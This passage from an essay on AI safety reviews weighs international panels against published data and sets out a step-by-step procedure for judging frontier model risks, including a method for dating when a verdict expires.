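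An international panel would be further from the companies, but could still have conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports that the United Nations' AI panel has close ties to donors who helped finance companies it has assessed. Such ties give critics a reason to distrust the panel's conclusions, though they don't show that the conclusions are wrong.

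Another approach is to rely less on panels and publish more data. Naam wants companies to compete to be the most open, and credits OpenAI with setting the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues against accepting AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Published data lets people who disagree with a panel check its work, as Canavan did when he found mistakes in the 1987 beam-weapon study. But companies can't safely publish everything about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and they can choose which figures to publish to suit themselves.

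Neither approach helps much if the tests are poor. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that advanced AI is exposing the limits of current testing. A panel with full access to a company would still need tasks hard enough to tell its newest models apart.

### A short procedure for an AI review

The procedure below combines practices from the weapons record with some that weapons reviewers never needed. The second column gives the evidence for each step.

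| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| State what the model would have to do, who would use it and what defences they would face | Some historical support: the Lexington group set no limit on the bomber's shield, and the Air Force exploited the omission |
| List the ways an attacker could succeed, and say which ones the verdict covers | The best historical support: all three wrong dismissals on engineering went beyond the designs the reviewers had examined |
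| Measure the gap, then give a range of dates based on slow and fast rates of progress | Some historical support: von Neumann's panel forecast warhead weights correctly; using several rates is conjecture |
| Test the model with the time, tools and computing power that a capable attacker would have | Conjecture |
| Ask a second team to repeat any result that decides the verdict | Historical support from the hafnium case |
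| Have members write down private probabilities before and after they talk | Support from research on forecasting, but not from weapons reviews |
| Report the probability of harm and the cost of each mistake separately from the recommendation | One historical case, the hydrogen bomb; calculating the costs is conjecture |
| Name a result that would change the verdict | Historical support from the hafnium case |
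| Set a date when the verdict expires | Conjecture |

A verdict's expiry date can be calculated with the same formula as the gap. If a model's time horizon is a quarter of what an attack requires, it must double twice, which would take about nine months at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling. A verdict that the model is too weak might then expire after four or five months, in case progress is twice as fast as expected. It should expire sooner if the company releases a new version or someone finds a better way to use the old one.
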